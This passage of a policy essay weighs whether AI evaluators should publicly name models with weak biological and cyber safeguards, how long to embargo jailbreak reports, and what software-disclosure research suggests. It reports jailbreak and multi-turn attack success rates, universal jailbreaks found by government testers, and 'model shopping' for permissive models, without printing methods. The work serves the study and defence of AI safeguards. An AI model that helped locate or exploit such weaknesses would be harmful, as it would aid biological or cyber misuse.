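An earlier Cisco study named eight open-weight models. According to Computer Weekly's *Popular LLMs dangerously vulnerable to iterative attacks, says Cisco*, attacks over several messages succeeded 25.86% of the time against Google's model and 92.78% against Mistral Large-2. In BioTIER, three newer Mistral models each refused only about a tenth of the dangerous prompts. Mistral's permissiveness had already been reported by then, so SecureBio added less to the attention hazard by naming these models than it would have by naming one that nobody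 had criticised.

### What government evaluators name

Britain's AI Security Institute has published both named and anonymous results. It named GPT-5.5 when it reported a universal jailbreak for cyber content, but its report on trends in frontier AI gave safeguard results in aggregate. Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body* reported that the institute had found a way past the safeguards of every system it tested, but that the time its testers needed to find a universal jailbreak had grown from minutes to several hours over several generations of models.

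The aggregate result helps readers judge whether the industry is making progress, without showing misusers which model to target. But customers can't act on it, and each developer can assume, or claim, that the quickly broken model was somebody else's.

The institute does tell developers what it finds. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said its job was to work directly with them to find and fix vulnerabilities before systems are widely used. The institute can therefore get repairs made without public pressure, but it also has a reason to stay on good terms with companies whose cooperation it needs. An outsider can't tell whether it left out the names to protect the public or to protect that relationship.

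The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation named DeepSeek V4 Pro in its report on hacking ability. The model is open-weight, so the centre could test it without DeepSeek's cooperation and didn't risk losing access by publishing. But the centre had a different conflict of interest, because it belongs to a government that is competing with China over AI. The suitable check is whether an evaluator also publishes results from the same test for models from its own country. BioTIER passes this check, because it reports that OpenAI's GPT-4 models and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, like DeepSeek V4 Pro, refused fewer than 30% of the dangerous prompts.

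### What buyers, regulators and competitors gain

Buyers need the name more than anyone. In Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds*, Amy Chang of Cisco says that buyers and regulators should ask how a model holds up against attackers who adapt. Nobody can answer that question about a product without naming it.

But buyers won't always choose the model that refuses more. The Next Web reported that Claude's restrictions blocked researchers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the American public health agency, during an outbreak of hantavirus. A laboratory with that experience might use a list of refusal rates to find the model that refuses least. SecureBio prints both scores side by side, which lets the laboratory look for a model that answers harmless questions and refuses dangerous ones, the combination SecureBio wants developers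 to aim for.

A regulator needs the name too, but the evaluator can supply it privately. If M's evaluator tells the authorities in the developer's country, they can demand an explanation without publicity. Naming M publicly also informs authorities the evaluator didn't think to tell, and legislators who may ask why the regulator has done nothing. It is the only option for evaluators with no contact in government.

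Naming a weak model advertises its competitors, which is a good reason to distrust findings about a single product. Richter gave ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta's Muse Spark the same preliminary tests but ran the detailed biological weapons tests only on Gemini. The preliminary results justified looking more closely at Gemini, but they can't show how the other three would have done in the detailed tests. An evaluator who names M can avoid giving its rivals an undeserved advantage by sending them the same 100 requests and publishing all the scores.

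Competitors can also learn that a weakness is shared across the industry. Most of BioTIER's 52 models answered every time on one topic, and a developer that saw only its own results might have taken this for an isolated fault. SecureBio can tell each developer privately which topic it was.

### What a misuser gains

The case against naming M is that naming it saves a misuser the trouble of finding it. If M answers plainly worded requests, finding it isn't much trouble. Someone with access to a dozen models could send five questions to each in about an hour, at a minute per question. BioTIER suggests that the search could be even shorter. DeepSeek-V3.1 alone answered 379 of the 398 dangerous prompts in at least four of ten attempts, and adding five more models raised the total only to 388. Marshall and colleagues call this kind of search "model shopping" and point out that it takes no technical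 skill beyond knowing which models exist.

The most permissive model may not be the most useful to a misuser. The Forum is worried about models that combine weak safeguards with real ability, and BioTIER measures only the safeguards. Marshall and colleagues found that the four leading closed models they retested in July together answered about 60% of the dangerous prompts, and that Claude Opus 4.8 answered none that the others had all refused. A misuser who wanted a more capable model therefore had fewer choices, and would gain more from knowing which of them had weak safeguards. SecureBio publishes a separate dashboard of benchmark results, so a determined reader can compare ability with permissiveness.

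Searching through hosted models is also risky for the misuser, because each developer can see the questions it receives. The Wall Street Journal reported on 25 July that hundreds of people had asked ChatGPT how to make biological weapons and poisons, according to CybersecAsia's *Investigative report reveals upgraded AI chatbot provided biological weapons instructions* (2026). OpenAI banned the accounts involved, according to The Next Web. Someone who tries a dozen models has to send dangerous questions to a dozen places, including the companies most likely to notice. A published ranking lets that person skip those companies and go straight to a lenient one. This is a stronger objection to naming the model than the hour it saves the misuser, though it doesn't apply to open-weight models, which people can question in private.

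Naming the model helps an attacker more when the weakness takes a jailbreak to exploit. An attacker who picked the wrong one of the four models on FAR.AI's leaderboard could waste thousands of dollars. If the evaluator names the model that is cheapest to break, the attacker knows where to spend the money, even if the evaluator reveals nothing about the method. But the same comparison also shows that model's developer and customers how far behind it is.

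Few people are likely to use this information for an attack. The Star's version of the Times investigation counts only a few dozen biological attacks worldwide since 1970, all fairly small. Far more buyers and regulators could use the model's name, but the harm from a single successful attack could be far greater than the benefit to any one of them. Comparing the sizes of the two groups therefore doesn't settle whether to name the model, and nobody has measured how often a published ranking has led someone intending misuse to a model.

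The case for naming a model is still stronger if the model is already public and answers harmful requests that are asked plainly. Naming it saves misusers little effort, since the weakness was already easy to find. It also lets buyers use the finding when they choose a model, and the developer is no longer protected by anonymity.

The branch of biology in which M failed can be withheld even if M is named, because it would tell a misuser what to ask and buyers don't need it to compare M with its rivals. SecureBio named every model but withheld its most widely answered topic. The Forum, which is cautious about naming models, similarly suggests in a footnote that evaluators may wish to keep the specific subfield private if the results make it hazardous.

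## Whether waiting for a fix reduces the risk

Delaying disclosure of M's weakness helps only if the developer fixes it before someone who would misuse it finds it. Until the fix, anyone who finds the weakness can use it, and people who could have taken precautions don't know they need to. Economists have studied the same trade-off in software.

### An economic model of disclosure timing

Arora, Telang and Xu (2008), in *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*, modelled a vendor that chooses when to release a patch and a planner that chooses how long the flaw stays secret. The planner acts in the public interest, as CERT/CC tries to. It can't write the patch or order the vendor to release it sooner, so it can influence the vendor only through the publication date.

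In a simplified model, let C be the vendor's cost of producing the patch, which rises if the vendor hurries. Let L be users' losses from attacks, which grow while the flaw is unpatched and grow faster once it is public. The best outcome for society minimises C + L, but the vendor minimises C + λL, where λ is the share of users' losses that the vendor bears, for example through lost sales. Suppose λ is 0.1 and another week's delay would cost users $1 million. The vendor's share of that loss is $100,000, so if finishing a week sooner would cost it $500,000, it will take the extra week, although society as a whole loses.

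Publishing a flaw before the patch is ready increases customers' losses. The vendor bears part of those losses, so a publication deadline gives it a reason to finish the patch sooner. Arora, Telang and Xu concluded that whoever sets the deadline should shorten the period of secrecy to speed up the patch, sometimes until the patch and the publication fall on the same day. They also found that a longer period doesn't always produce a better patch.

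This result depends on the share of the losses that the vendor bears. If that share were zero, no publication date would change the vendor's behaviour in the theoretical model, and early publication would only add to the losses. Most of the harm from the AI model would fall on people who aren't the vendor's customers, so the vendor's share is probably small. A deadline therefore has to work mainly through embarrassment and pressure from regulators. The evaluator can create both by publishing the AI model's name and failure rate while withholding the method for causing the failures, which would add most to the losses.

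### A worked example

The trade-off can be reduced to multiplying the number of misuse attempts per day by the number of days M stays unfixed. This is Schneier's window of exposure with one more option, in which the evaluator publishes only M's name. All the numbers below are invented.

| Course | Misuse attempts per day | Days until the fix | Total attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private report | 0.01 | 90 | 0.9 |
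| Publication with the method | 0.2 | 10 | 2 |
| Publication of the name alone | 0.02 | 30 | 0.6 |

Publishing the method brings the fastest fix but the most misuse, because it makes attempts 20 times as frequent as under a private report and the fix only nine times as fast. It would lead to less misuse than a private report only if the fix arrived in under 4.5 days, one-twentieth of the 90 days a private report takes. Publishing the name alone doubles the rate of attempts, so it leads to less misuse than a private report if the fix arrives in under 45 days.

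Changing one assumption at a time can put any of the three courses first:

| Assumption | Private report | With the method | Name alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 0.9 | 2 | **0.6** |
| The developer fixes M within 20 days of a private report | **0.2** | 2 | 0.6 |
| The name attracts 0.05 attempts a day | **0.9** | 2 | 1.5 |
| People who find the weakness unaided add 0.1 attempts a day | 9.9 | **3** | 3.6 |
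| Nobody can fix M, and the count runs for a year | **3.65** | 73 | 7.3 |

An evaluator can also report privately and name M after 30 days if the developer hasn't fixed it. With the original numbers, a fix on day 30 limits the total to 0.3 attempts. If the developer misses the deadline and needs 30 more days after M is named, the total is 0.3 + 0.6 = 0.9, no worse than the 90-day private report. This approach is better than naming M at once if the developer has a more than 50% chance of meeting the deadline.

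The calculation has some large gaps. It counts attempts, but one successful biological attack could matter more than thousands of failed ones. It also covers only the period before the fix, although M's 40 answers would still be useful afterward to anyone who had a copy, and it leaves out other models on which the same jailbreak might work.

### Why software may be a poor guide

Many arguments for publishing AI research came from software security, but Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) warned in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* that these arguments might not apply to AI. They were writing about OpenAI's 2019 decision to delay releasing the full version of GPT-2, an early text generator, for fear that people would use it to mass-produce fake news. Critics of the delay argued, as Schneier had about software, that attackers could build their own version anyway and that defenders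 needed to study the danger.

Shevlane and Dafoe considered separately what publication gives attackers and what it gives defenders. Attackers gain little if they could have found the information independently or couldn't use it. Publication therefore most helps attackers in a "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to apply a discovery but not to make it. Defenders gain if they didn't already know of the problem, a good solution exists, and they can spread it easily.

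Software flaws are relatively easy to defend against because vendors can often write a patch within weeks and distribute it over the internet. A flaw in master-key systems, which a researcher published in 2003, was much harder to fix because building owners would have had to replace locks by hand. Misuse of AI can be harder still to defend against when it exploits ordinary social habits. Criminals have used an artificial voice to impersonate a chief executive on the telephone, and nobody can patch people's habit of recognising each other by voice. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would harm security more than help it in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than in computer security.

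Shevlane and Dafoe were writing about AI research in general, and their argument only partly fits a safeguard weakness. If M is a hosted model, its developer can repair it centrally, as a company repairs its website. If M is open-weight, the copies are more like locks, which have to be replaced one by one. In either case, once M has helped someone make a pathogen, defenders may have no vaccine or treatment to deploy, as Shevlane and Dafoe also point out.

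If beginners can use a jailbreak by pasting it in, publishing it can still do harm even when experts could find it independently, because more people can use it who couldn't have found it themselves.

### How often other people find the same weakness

The private report in the example looks good partly because so few misusers find the weakness on their own. Older research on software gives some support for a low figure. RAND's *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a 2017 report on flaws whose finders kept them secret, estimates that others rediscover about 5.7% of such flaws each year. At a steady rate, that would be about 1.4% during a 90-day embargo.

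*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) found more duplication. It examined over 2,600 software flaws and counted a rediscovery only when different parties had reported the same flaw. The overall rediscovery rate was 12.7%, with product rates ranging from 10.8% for Google's Chrome browser to 21.9% for Android. In those two products, more than 60% of rediscoveries came within a month of the first report. The 12.7% isn't an annual rate, so it can't be compared directly with RAND's figure. The two studies also covered different flaws, and people who look for Chrome bugs to claim a reward are probably more likely to find the same ones than people who keep their discoveries secret.

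AI tools have since made duplicates more common. Lang (2026), who works on security at the software company Red Hat, wrote in April that independent groups using language models were reporting the same flaws during the embargo. In *Re: Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, Bagnall (2026) estimated that "maybe a third" of valid security bugs in Samba, a widely used file-sharing program, were being reported more than once. These are maintainers' impressions, but they match the Linux developers' experience of receiving reports of the same bug from several people on the same day.

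Some embargoes have failed as a result. According to iTnews' *Parallel bug discovery triggers premature Linux LPE disclosure*, a second discovery led to the early disclosure of a Linux flaw in May 2026. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI's effect on finding and fixing software flaws, describes a worse case from October. Three parties reported the same flaw in PHP, a programming language many websites use, within six weeks, and attackers tried to exploit it before the embargo ended.

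However, a second researcher who finds a flaw won't necessarily use it in an attack. Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows* reported that attackers were known to have used 14 of 1,061 flaws found with AI, or 1.3%, about the same share as for flaws in general. Lbath and colleagues also found no sign that attacks were coming sooner after disclosure. Each year, 24% to 30% of the flaws that the American cybersecurity agency CISA listed as exploited within 90 days of their public record were on its list by the day the record appeared. Attackers had evidently found many of those without the public record, but most flaws never reach the list.

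More frequent rediscovery would matter less if vendors were also fixing flaws faster, but Lbath and colleagues found little change in how long fixes take. They examined 1,417 advisories from the Zero Day Initiative, a programme that buys flaws from researchers and reports them to vendors. In every year from 2016 to 2026, the median time from report to fix was between 96 and 119 days. iTnews reported that the developer Greg Dahlman told a Linux security discussion that AI had made flaws much easier to find without making patches correspondingly easier to produce, and that shorter embargoes wouldn't solve this. He is right that a shorter embargo doesn't make a patch easier to produce, but a long embargo protects less when other people are likely to find the flaw before it ends.

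Nobody has published a comparable rediscovery rate for AI safeguards. The rate is probably high for weaknesses that plainly worded requests expose. In spring 2026, for example, Richter and SecureBio separately found weak biological safeguards in Gemini models. An embargo on that kind of finding mainly keeps publicity from attracting more people to M.

For jailbreaks, even an accurate rediscovery rate could mislead. Suppose M has 100 jailbreaks that are equally easy to find. Two people who each find one have only a 1% chance of finding the same one, which makes the evaluator's discovery look safe. But a misuser can use any of the other 99, so a developer that blocks only the reported one barely reduces the risk. One of Barton-Cooper and Gleave helped to find many universal jailbreaks, which suggests that this problem is real. Waiting for a fix is worthwhile if the fix blocks the reported jailbreak's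 whole class.

### Hosted models

The developer of a hosted model can retrain it to refuse, change its instructions, add an external filter or withdraw it. These measures take very different amounts of time, which explains much of Google's disagreement with Barton-Cooper and Gleave. Google's view that fixes need long-term work applies to changing a model's behaviour across every phrasing of a request. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some fixes are quick, as adding a filter that recognises an attack can be.

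The cases of Grok 4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro give each side some support. xAI's first filters arrived within a week but didn't work, whereas Gemini's BioTIER score rose sharply within weeks, apparently because of a new filter. That improvement shows how quickly a finished filter can take effect, but not how long a new one takes to develop. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it, but they give no figures for how long that takes.

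An embargo should therefore last long enough for the developer to add a filter, but the evaluator shouldn't extend it to cover the retraining of M. Retraining could take many months, and the filter would provide most of the protection in the meantime. The evaluator needs to test the filter before counting M as fixed, and again later, because BioTIER's repeat tests showed that safeguards can weaken as well as improve.

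### Older versions that remain available

A developer's newest model may refuse requests that an older model it still offers will answer, as NBC News found at OpenAI and The New York Times found at Anthropic. The older model can greatly lengthen the exposure. In the worked example, publishing the method leads to two attempts before M's developer fixes the current version on day 10. Suppose the previous version has the same weakness and isn't fixed until day 90, and a quarter of the attempts move to it after day 10. That adds 0.05 attempts a day for 80 days, or four attempts, which triples the total to six.

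A filter outside the model is useful here because the developer can often put the same one in front of several versions instead of retraining each one. The developer could also withdraw the old version, though this would disrupt businesses somewhat if they have built products on it. Anthropic defends offering an older Claude on the grounds that it is less likely to provide harmful information. This is partly persuasive, because a weak safeguard matters less on a less capable model, but the developer should have to show it by testing the old version on the requests that the new one refuses. The evaluator should ask which versions remain available before agreeing that the embargo can end.

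### Weaknesses that several developers share

If a jailbreak works on models from several developers, the slowest repair determines how long the method stays dangerous. Suppose M's developer fixes it in 10 days and the developer of a rival model, N, takes 60. If the evaluator publishes the method on day 10, there would be ten attempts on N over the next 50 days, at 0.2 a day. Waiting until day 60 would reduce that to 0.5 attempts, at the private rate of 0.01 a day. Bagnall similarly argues that it has become more important for everyone to patch software at the same time, because AI helps people turn a patch or announcement into an attack.

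An evaluator who waits for every developer to fix a flaw may never publish. *Whisper Leak* (2025) describes a privacy flaw that could let an eavesdropper infer the subject of an encrypted conversation with a chatbot. The researchers began notifying 28 providers in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI fixed the problem in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. Other providers declined to fix it, and several never replied despite repeated reminders. The researchers published in November.

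If the researchers had published when the first companies were ready, they would have exposed Mistral's and Microsoft's customers. After October, waiting longer would have done little for the customers of companies that had refused. The same timetable would be harder to defend for a biological jailbreak, because publishing the method would expose everyone to misuse of the unrepaired models. On the November date, the evaluator could name the developers that hadn't acted and continue to withhold the method.

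Telling several developers is easiest if one of them can pass the warning on. Barton-Cooper and Gleave note that the Frontier Model Forum has arranged an information-sharing agreement among its members, which include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They want the members to use it regularly for jailbreaks and to publish how much they use it. Outsiders can't currently tell whether a report to one member reaches the others, so an evaluator should contact each developer directly if free to do so.

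### Open-weight models that people have already downloaded

For downloaded copies of an open-weight model, there is no fix to wait for, and even a safer replacement may not stay safe. *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*, by Wei, Siegel and Henderson, describes tests of Evo 2, an open-weight model trained on DNA. Its developers had tried to make it safer by removing data about dangerous viruses before training. The researchers largely undid this with less than an hour of further training on a single processor. They caution that Evo 2's predictions are still too modest and unreliable to be easily turned into a weapon. A chatbot's refusals are a different kind of safeguard, but they are also vulnerable because anyone who holds the files can change the model.

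Private notice can still help people other than those who hold old copies. Many people use open-weight models through hosting companies, which can add filters or switch to the new version. The developer can test its next model for the same weakness before release, and so can other developers whose models share the design or training data. If the weakness concerns hacking, the makers of the software at risk can look for flaws and patch them. If it concerns biology, companies that sell synthetic DNA can check their screening, and health agencies can review their preparations.

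These groups need different information. The hosting companies may need the jailbreak to test their filters, but a health agency needs only the topic and the severity. An evaluator could give them a few weeks and then publish the model's name and failure rate, but should keep the jailbreak private indefinitely. An embargo longer than these groups need would leave buyers uninformed without repairing any downloaded copies.

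Fixing a hosted model also becomes less valuable as open-weight models catch up. Lbath and colleagues found that open-weight models typically matched closed models' scores on twelve computer-security benchmarks about eight months later, and they cite other estimates of four to seven months. If M is hosted and its developer takes eight months to stop it from helping hackers, the hackers may by then be able to download a model with similar skills and remove its safeguards.

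## Whether developers fix weaknesses when reports stay private

An evaluator who reports a weakness only to the model's developer relies on that developer to fix it without public pressure. Researchers have tested whether software vendors do this by comparing the dates of reports, patches and publication. For AI models, most of the evidence comes from the developers and evaluators involved.

### Software vendors' response to publication

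Arora, Krishnan, Telang and Yang used records from CERT/CC and the SecurityFocus database to compare software flaws that were already public with flaws that only the vendor and a few others knew about. A flaw can become public while the vendor is still working on it, so they estimated the chance that an unpatched flaw would be patched on any given day. Publication raised that chance to nearly two and a half times its private level. If the daily chance was 1% in private, it would take 69 days for half the flaws to be patched, compared with 27 days at 2.5%.

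In the worked example about M, publishing the name doubled the rate of misuse attempts and publishing the method multiplied it by 20. A repair two and a half times as fast, as estimated above, would more than offset the doubling but not the twentyfold increase. However, the attempt rates are invented, and an AI developer may respond to publicity less than a software vendor does.

The data are mixed. The Shape of Code's *Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response?* (2016) replotted them and found that public flaws had stayed unpatched longer than private ones. The post suggested that finders tended to report the most dangerous flaws privately and that vendors worked on those first. After adjusting for severity and other factors, it concluded that patches for private flaws took 35% longer, or 63% in a revised model. However, in this type of model a positive coefficient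 means an earlier patch, and the average effect calculated for private reports is positive, which would mean private flaws were patched sooner. The post either labelled the variable the wrong way round or misread the result, so neither percentage is reliable.

### A deadline tested before and after

The Zero Day Initiative made a better test possible on 4 August 2010, when it announced a six-month disclosure deadline for the flaws it reports to vendors. *Are Vulnerability Disclosure Deadlines Justified?* (McQueen, Wright and Wellman, 2011) compared flaws reported during 87 days well before the announcement with those reported during the 87 days after it.

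| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported | 56 | 81 |
| Median time from report to announcement | 190 days | 118 days |
| Not patched within six months | 29 (51.8%) | 21 (25.9%) |
| Announced without a patch | 1 | 12 |

The share of flaws not fixed within six months halved, and a difference that large would arise by chance only about once in a thousand comparisons. Vendors produced most of the patches before the programme published anything, so the threat of publication seems to have been enough to prompt them. The improvement appears to have lasted, since the programme's median time to a fix stayed under four months in every year that Lbath and colleagues examined.

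The Zero Day Initiative's deadline may not explain all of the improvement, because Google's security team and the security firm Rapid7 also announced deadlines that year. A drawback of the deadline was that 12 of the 81 later flaws (15%) became public without a patch, compared with one of the earlier 56. But publishing unpatched flaws showed vendors that the programme would enforce its deadline. Within days of the date it had set, it published 16 unpatched flaws that were already waiting when it announced the deadline.

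Project Zero also credits deadlines with speeding up repairs. Over seven years, one vendor became 40% faster at responding to reports about the same product, and another doubled the frequency of its security updates. The team chose these examples itself and did not name the vendors, so they are weaker evidence than the before-and-after comparison.

McQueen and colleagues also looked at Pwn2Own, an annual contest in which hackers break into well-known products. The audience learns which product failed, while the vendor gets the technical details. This is close to publishing M's name without the jailbreak. Vendors patched seven of 15 contest flaws from 2007 to 2010 (47%) within 60 days, compared with about 17% of the programme's flaws in general. After a contestant hacked Firefox in 2009, a member of Mozilla's security team wrote that "we need to focus on it" because the bug was so prominent.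 Yet five of the 15 flaws had no patch after at least 310 days. Embarrassment seems to have sped up some patches and done little for others, though 15 flaws is a small sample.

### Attacks after publication

Publication may speed up attackers as well as vendors. In *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006) recorded traffic to 14 honeypots, decoy computers with no legitimate users, so any traffic to them is suspect. They did this during nine periods of about a week between November 2002 and December 2003. They checked the traffic for attempts to exploit 328 randomly chosen flaws and found attempts on only 44.

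Publishing a flaw without a patch added 0.74 attacks per computer per day in a simple comparison, but only 0.11 in a regression that accounted for lasting differences between flaws, so the direction of the effect is better established than its size. When attacks followed publication, the first came after an average of 40 days if there was no patch and 16 days if the vendor released one at the same time, probably because attackers learned from the patch.

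A much larger study suggests that early attacks may not mean more attacks overall. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (2015), by Sabyasachi Mitra and Sam Ransbotham, analysed 2.4 billion alerts from intrusion detection systems at 960 firms. Immediate publication made attacks start sooner and reach more of the firms. But Mitra and Ransbotham wrote in a post for the LSE Business Review that the attacks also ended sooner, and that the total was about the same as when finders told vendors first. They inferred that firms had put defences in place faster, and that attackers moved on when the flaw stopped working.

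These findings depend on software users being able to protect themselves. A firm that hears of a flaw can block the affected service or watch for break-ins, which is why attacks end sooner. The potential victims of a biological attack have no comparable defence, so publishing a biological jailbreak could make attacks start earlier without making them end sooner. An attacker also wouldn't need 40 days to make a jailbreak usable if pasting it into a chat window is enough.

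### Private testing by governments

The best evidence that private reports can lead AI developers to fix weaknesses comes from two government testers, CAISI in the United States and AISI in Britain. Both tested OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems under voluntary agreements, and the companies described the results in September 2025.

According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), UK AISI began testing OpenAI's biological safeguards in May 2025 and continued through the launches of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. The institute reported weaknesses, OpenAI strengthened the safeguards, and the institute tested them again. The teams met about once a week. The institute submitted more than a dozen detailed reports, which led OpenAI to change the product, how it enforced its rules and how it trained its filters. By the end, the institute considered the whole system substantially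 stronger. Finding a universal jailbreak now took sophisticated methods and set off so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have banned an ordinary attacker before they found one.

Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes a similar process, with daily contact at critical times. After the testers found one universal jailbreak, Anthropic redesigned the safeguard to address the underlying weakness instead of blocking only the reported jailbreak.

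The institutes have endorsed these accounts without adding much detail. UK AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirms that the institute had extensive access, including to tools and safeguard designs that outsiders can't see. NIST, the American standards agency that houses CAISI, refers to concrete improvements and directs readers to the companies' posts. Neither company says how many reported weaknesses it left unfixed or how long it took to repair its safeguards against biological misuse. The accounts therefore establish that private reports led to repairs, but not what share of reports did.

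OpenAI's fastest repair was to two security flaws that CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent, which could have let an attacker take over a user's session. OpenAI fixed them within one business day. The flaws endangered its customers, so it had a commercial reason to hurry. It has less commercial reason to hurry over a biological weakness that mainly endangers other people. Biological safeguards are also harder to repair, which may be much of the reason those repairs took longer.

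The institutes also had advantages that independent researchers lack. The companies had invited them, given them inside information and assigned engineers to work with them, and a government can put pressure on a company without publishing anything. But even an institute needs the developer's consent to test a model before release. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reported that Anthropic had withheld Claude Mythos 5.1 from the British institute, which therefore lost the chance to find weaknesses before launch.

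### Reports from people the developer didn't invite

The clearest example of a private report that apparently led to no action is the jailbreak Barton-Cooper reported to xAI in October 2025. Ten months later he had received only an automated reply, even though one of his screenshots appeared to show clear, step-by-step guidance on building a highly destructive chemical weapon.

xAI may still have fixed the weakness, since a company can fix a model without answering the person who reported it, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave don't say whether they tried the jailbreak again. But without a reply, a finder can't tell whether to wait, retest or warn someone else. xAI had acted faster after the public criticism of Grok 4, though its first filters didn't work.

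Better-connected testers get answers, but they can't be sure developers will fix the weaknesses they report. Developers dispute the severity of findings, set their own timetables, and don't guarantee Gleave's organisation, FAR.AI, that they will act on a finding. Barton-Cooper and Gleave have also had to contact people on the relevant teams personally to get attention, which most researchers can't do.

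Both work in the field they want to reform. They propose year-round paid reporting programmes and an independent clearinghouse that would employ outside specialists and give researchers public credit. These changes could benefit people like them and organisations like FAR.AI. But Gleave also has a reason not to exaggerate, because FAR.AI depends on developers' goodwill for its pre-launch work. Their general complaints are hard to check because neither names the developers that disputed findings or says when any weaknesses were fixed.

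A wider survey supports their complaint about reporting channels. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) examined the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors and found that only 46, or 17%, clearly invited reports about AI weaknesses and explained how to submit them. Some of those 46 excluded such reports from rewards and handled them through a separate channel. Vendors most often left their existing security policies unchanged. A vendor with an unclear policy may still fix the weaknesses reported to it, but it will probably receive fewer reports.

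### Liability and reputation

Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that fear of lawsuits discourages developers from engaging with reports. Under tort law, people harmed by a company's carelessness can sue it for compensation. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, think many American courts would hear a claim that a developer failed to take reasonable measures against misuse. A developer can often escape liability if it couldn't have foreseen the misuse, but that defence is much weaker if an evaluator has already told it that M answered 40 of 100 dangerous requests.

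Ketan Ramakrishnan expects the threat of liability to discourage developers from investigating and disclosing poorly understood risks. In a 2026 article whose abstract appears in The ALI Adviser, he calls this effect "actively perverse". He wants government bodies or neutral experts to have the power to investigate instead.

However, ignoring a report is a poor legal strategy. The message still exists, and an automated reply helps prove the company received it. A developer that repaired M promptly could show a court that it had taken care, whereas one that ignored the warning would look worse than if nobody had sent it. Fear of liability is therefore a better explanation for why a developer might not invite reports than for why it stays silent after receiving one.

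Liability also encourages repairs less than it might seem to. Van der Merwe and colleagues explain that victims have to connect their injury to a particular model, and that a company can't pay more than it has. A biological attack could cause far more harm than any developer could compensate, so the threat of damages doesn't reflect the full danger. Developers still take liability seriously. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, OpenAI testified in April 2026 for a bill to limit developers' liability for mass harm, then backed away after public criticism.

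Reputation gives developers another reason to play down findings. They like to advertise that their models withstood outside testing, which is hard to do after accepting that somebody found a universal jailbreak. In software, Telang and Wattal found that vendors lost market value when flaws in their products became public. But a developer that repairs M quietly avoids most of the embarrassment, so concern for its reputation is a reason to hide the weakness, but not necessarily to leave it unfixed. The danger is that the developer persuades itself the finding is minor and gives the repair low priority.

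### Developers' reasons for confidentiality

Developers also have good reasons to keep reports private besides the danger of releasing an unfixed jailbreak. The government testers had access that a real attacker wouldn't have. OpenAI let the British institute see the reasoning of its internal monitors and turned off the system that bans suspicious accounts. Some of the resulting reports described weaknesses that an ordinary attacker would have had great difficulty finding, so publishing them could have helped attackers far more than buyers.

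Confidentiality also gives developers a reason to provide this access. Anthropic gave the government teams its safeguard designs and records of known weaknesses, which let them focus on the most promising places to look. Sharing this information would have been reckless if the testers could publish whatever they found. But these reasons justify keeping only the method and the inside information secret, while secrecy in the biological bounties can also extend to the date of a report and whether the developer fixed the weakness.

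### Whether a deadline could be enough

A deadline gives a developer a reason to fix M because it raises the expected cost of delay. Suppose the developer would save $1 million by putting off the repair but lose $5 million if the public learned that it had left M unfixed. It comes out ahead by waiting if the chance of exposure is below 20%. If a contract forbids publication and leaks are rare, that chance might be 5%, so the expected loss is only $250,000. If the evaluator publishes nine times out of ten when a deadline passes, the expected loss is $4.5 million and the developer does better to fix M. These figures are invented, but the same reasoning explains how a deadline can work even though most developers who face one never suffer the penalty.

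The $5 million must be the extra amount the developer would lose if the report came out with M unfixed rather than fixed. If the report would be equally damaging either way, repairing M would save the developer nothing. The evaluator should therefore promise to retest M shortly before the deadline and to report the result prominently. A report that M answered 40 of 100 requests in March and two in June is much better for the developer than one that M answered 40 in March and still answers 38.

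The evaluator must also be willing to carry out the threat. Project Zero can threaten to publish a flaw in full because it will do so. Developers know that a responsible evaluator wouldn't release a working biological jailbreak, so threatening to release one has little force. Barton-Cooper withheld his method even after ten months without a proper answer. An evaluator can more believably threaten to publish M's name, the failure rate, the date of the report and the developer's response. This would also reduce the main drawback of the Zero Day Initiative's deadline, because a developer missing the deadline wouldn't give attackers the method.

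If a vendor says it won't fix a problem that Project Zero has reported, the team stops treating the problem as a security flaw and publishes the details. Project Zero believes vendors now assess its reports more carefully as a result. An evaluator could adapt this rule by publishing M's name and failure rate as soon as M's developer calls the finding harmless. The developer couldn't then easily object that publication was dangerous. But the evaluator should still withhold M's answers, because the developer may be wrong that they are harmless.

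A developer may not take a lone researcher's deadline seriously, because it has no record to judge whether the researcher will follow through. The Zero Day Initiative and Project Zero could build such a record because they report flaws constantly. Arora, Krishnan, Telang and Yang also found that vendors patched faster when the disclosure came from CERT/CC. The clearinghouse that Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose could fill the same role for AI, as long as its agreements with developers left it free to publish.

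Nobody has yet measured whether deadlines speed up the repair of AI safeguards. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want their clearinghouse to publish how long it takes to fix each model, which would supply that data. If the clearinghouse first collected those times without a deadline, then introduced one on an announced date, researchers could repeat the comparison that McQueen and colleagues made for software.

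## Whether withheld details can reach only the right people

The jailbreak and the 40 answers should usually stay private, whatever else an evaluator publishes about model M, but some people outside the developer still need to see them. Biologists have been trying to arrange this kind of restricted access since 2011, when the American government promised a system for it in response to two bird flu studies. Within four months, the government had given up on having a system ready for those studies.

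### The two bird flu studies

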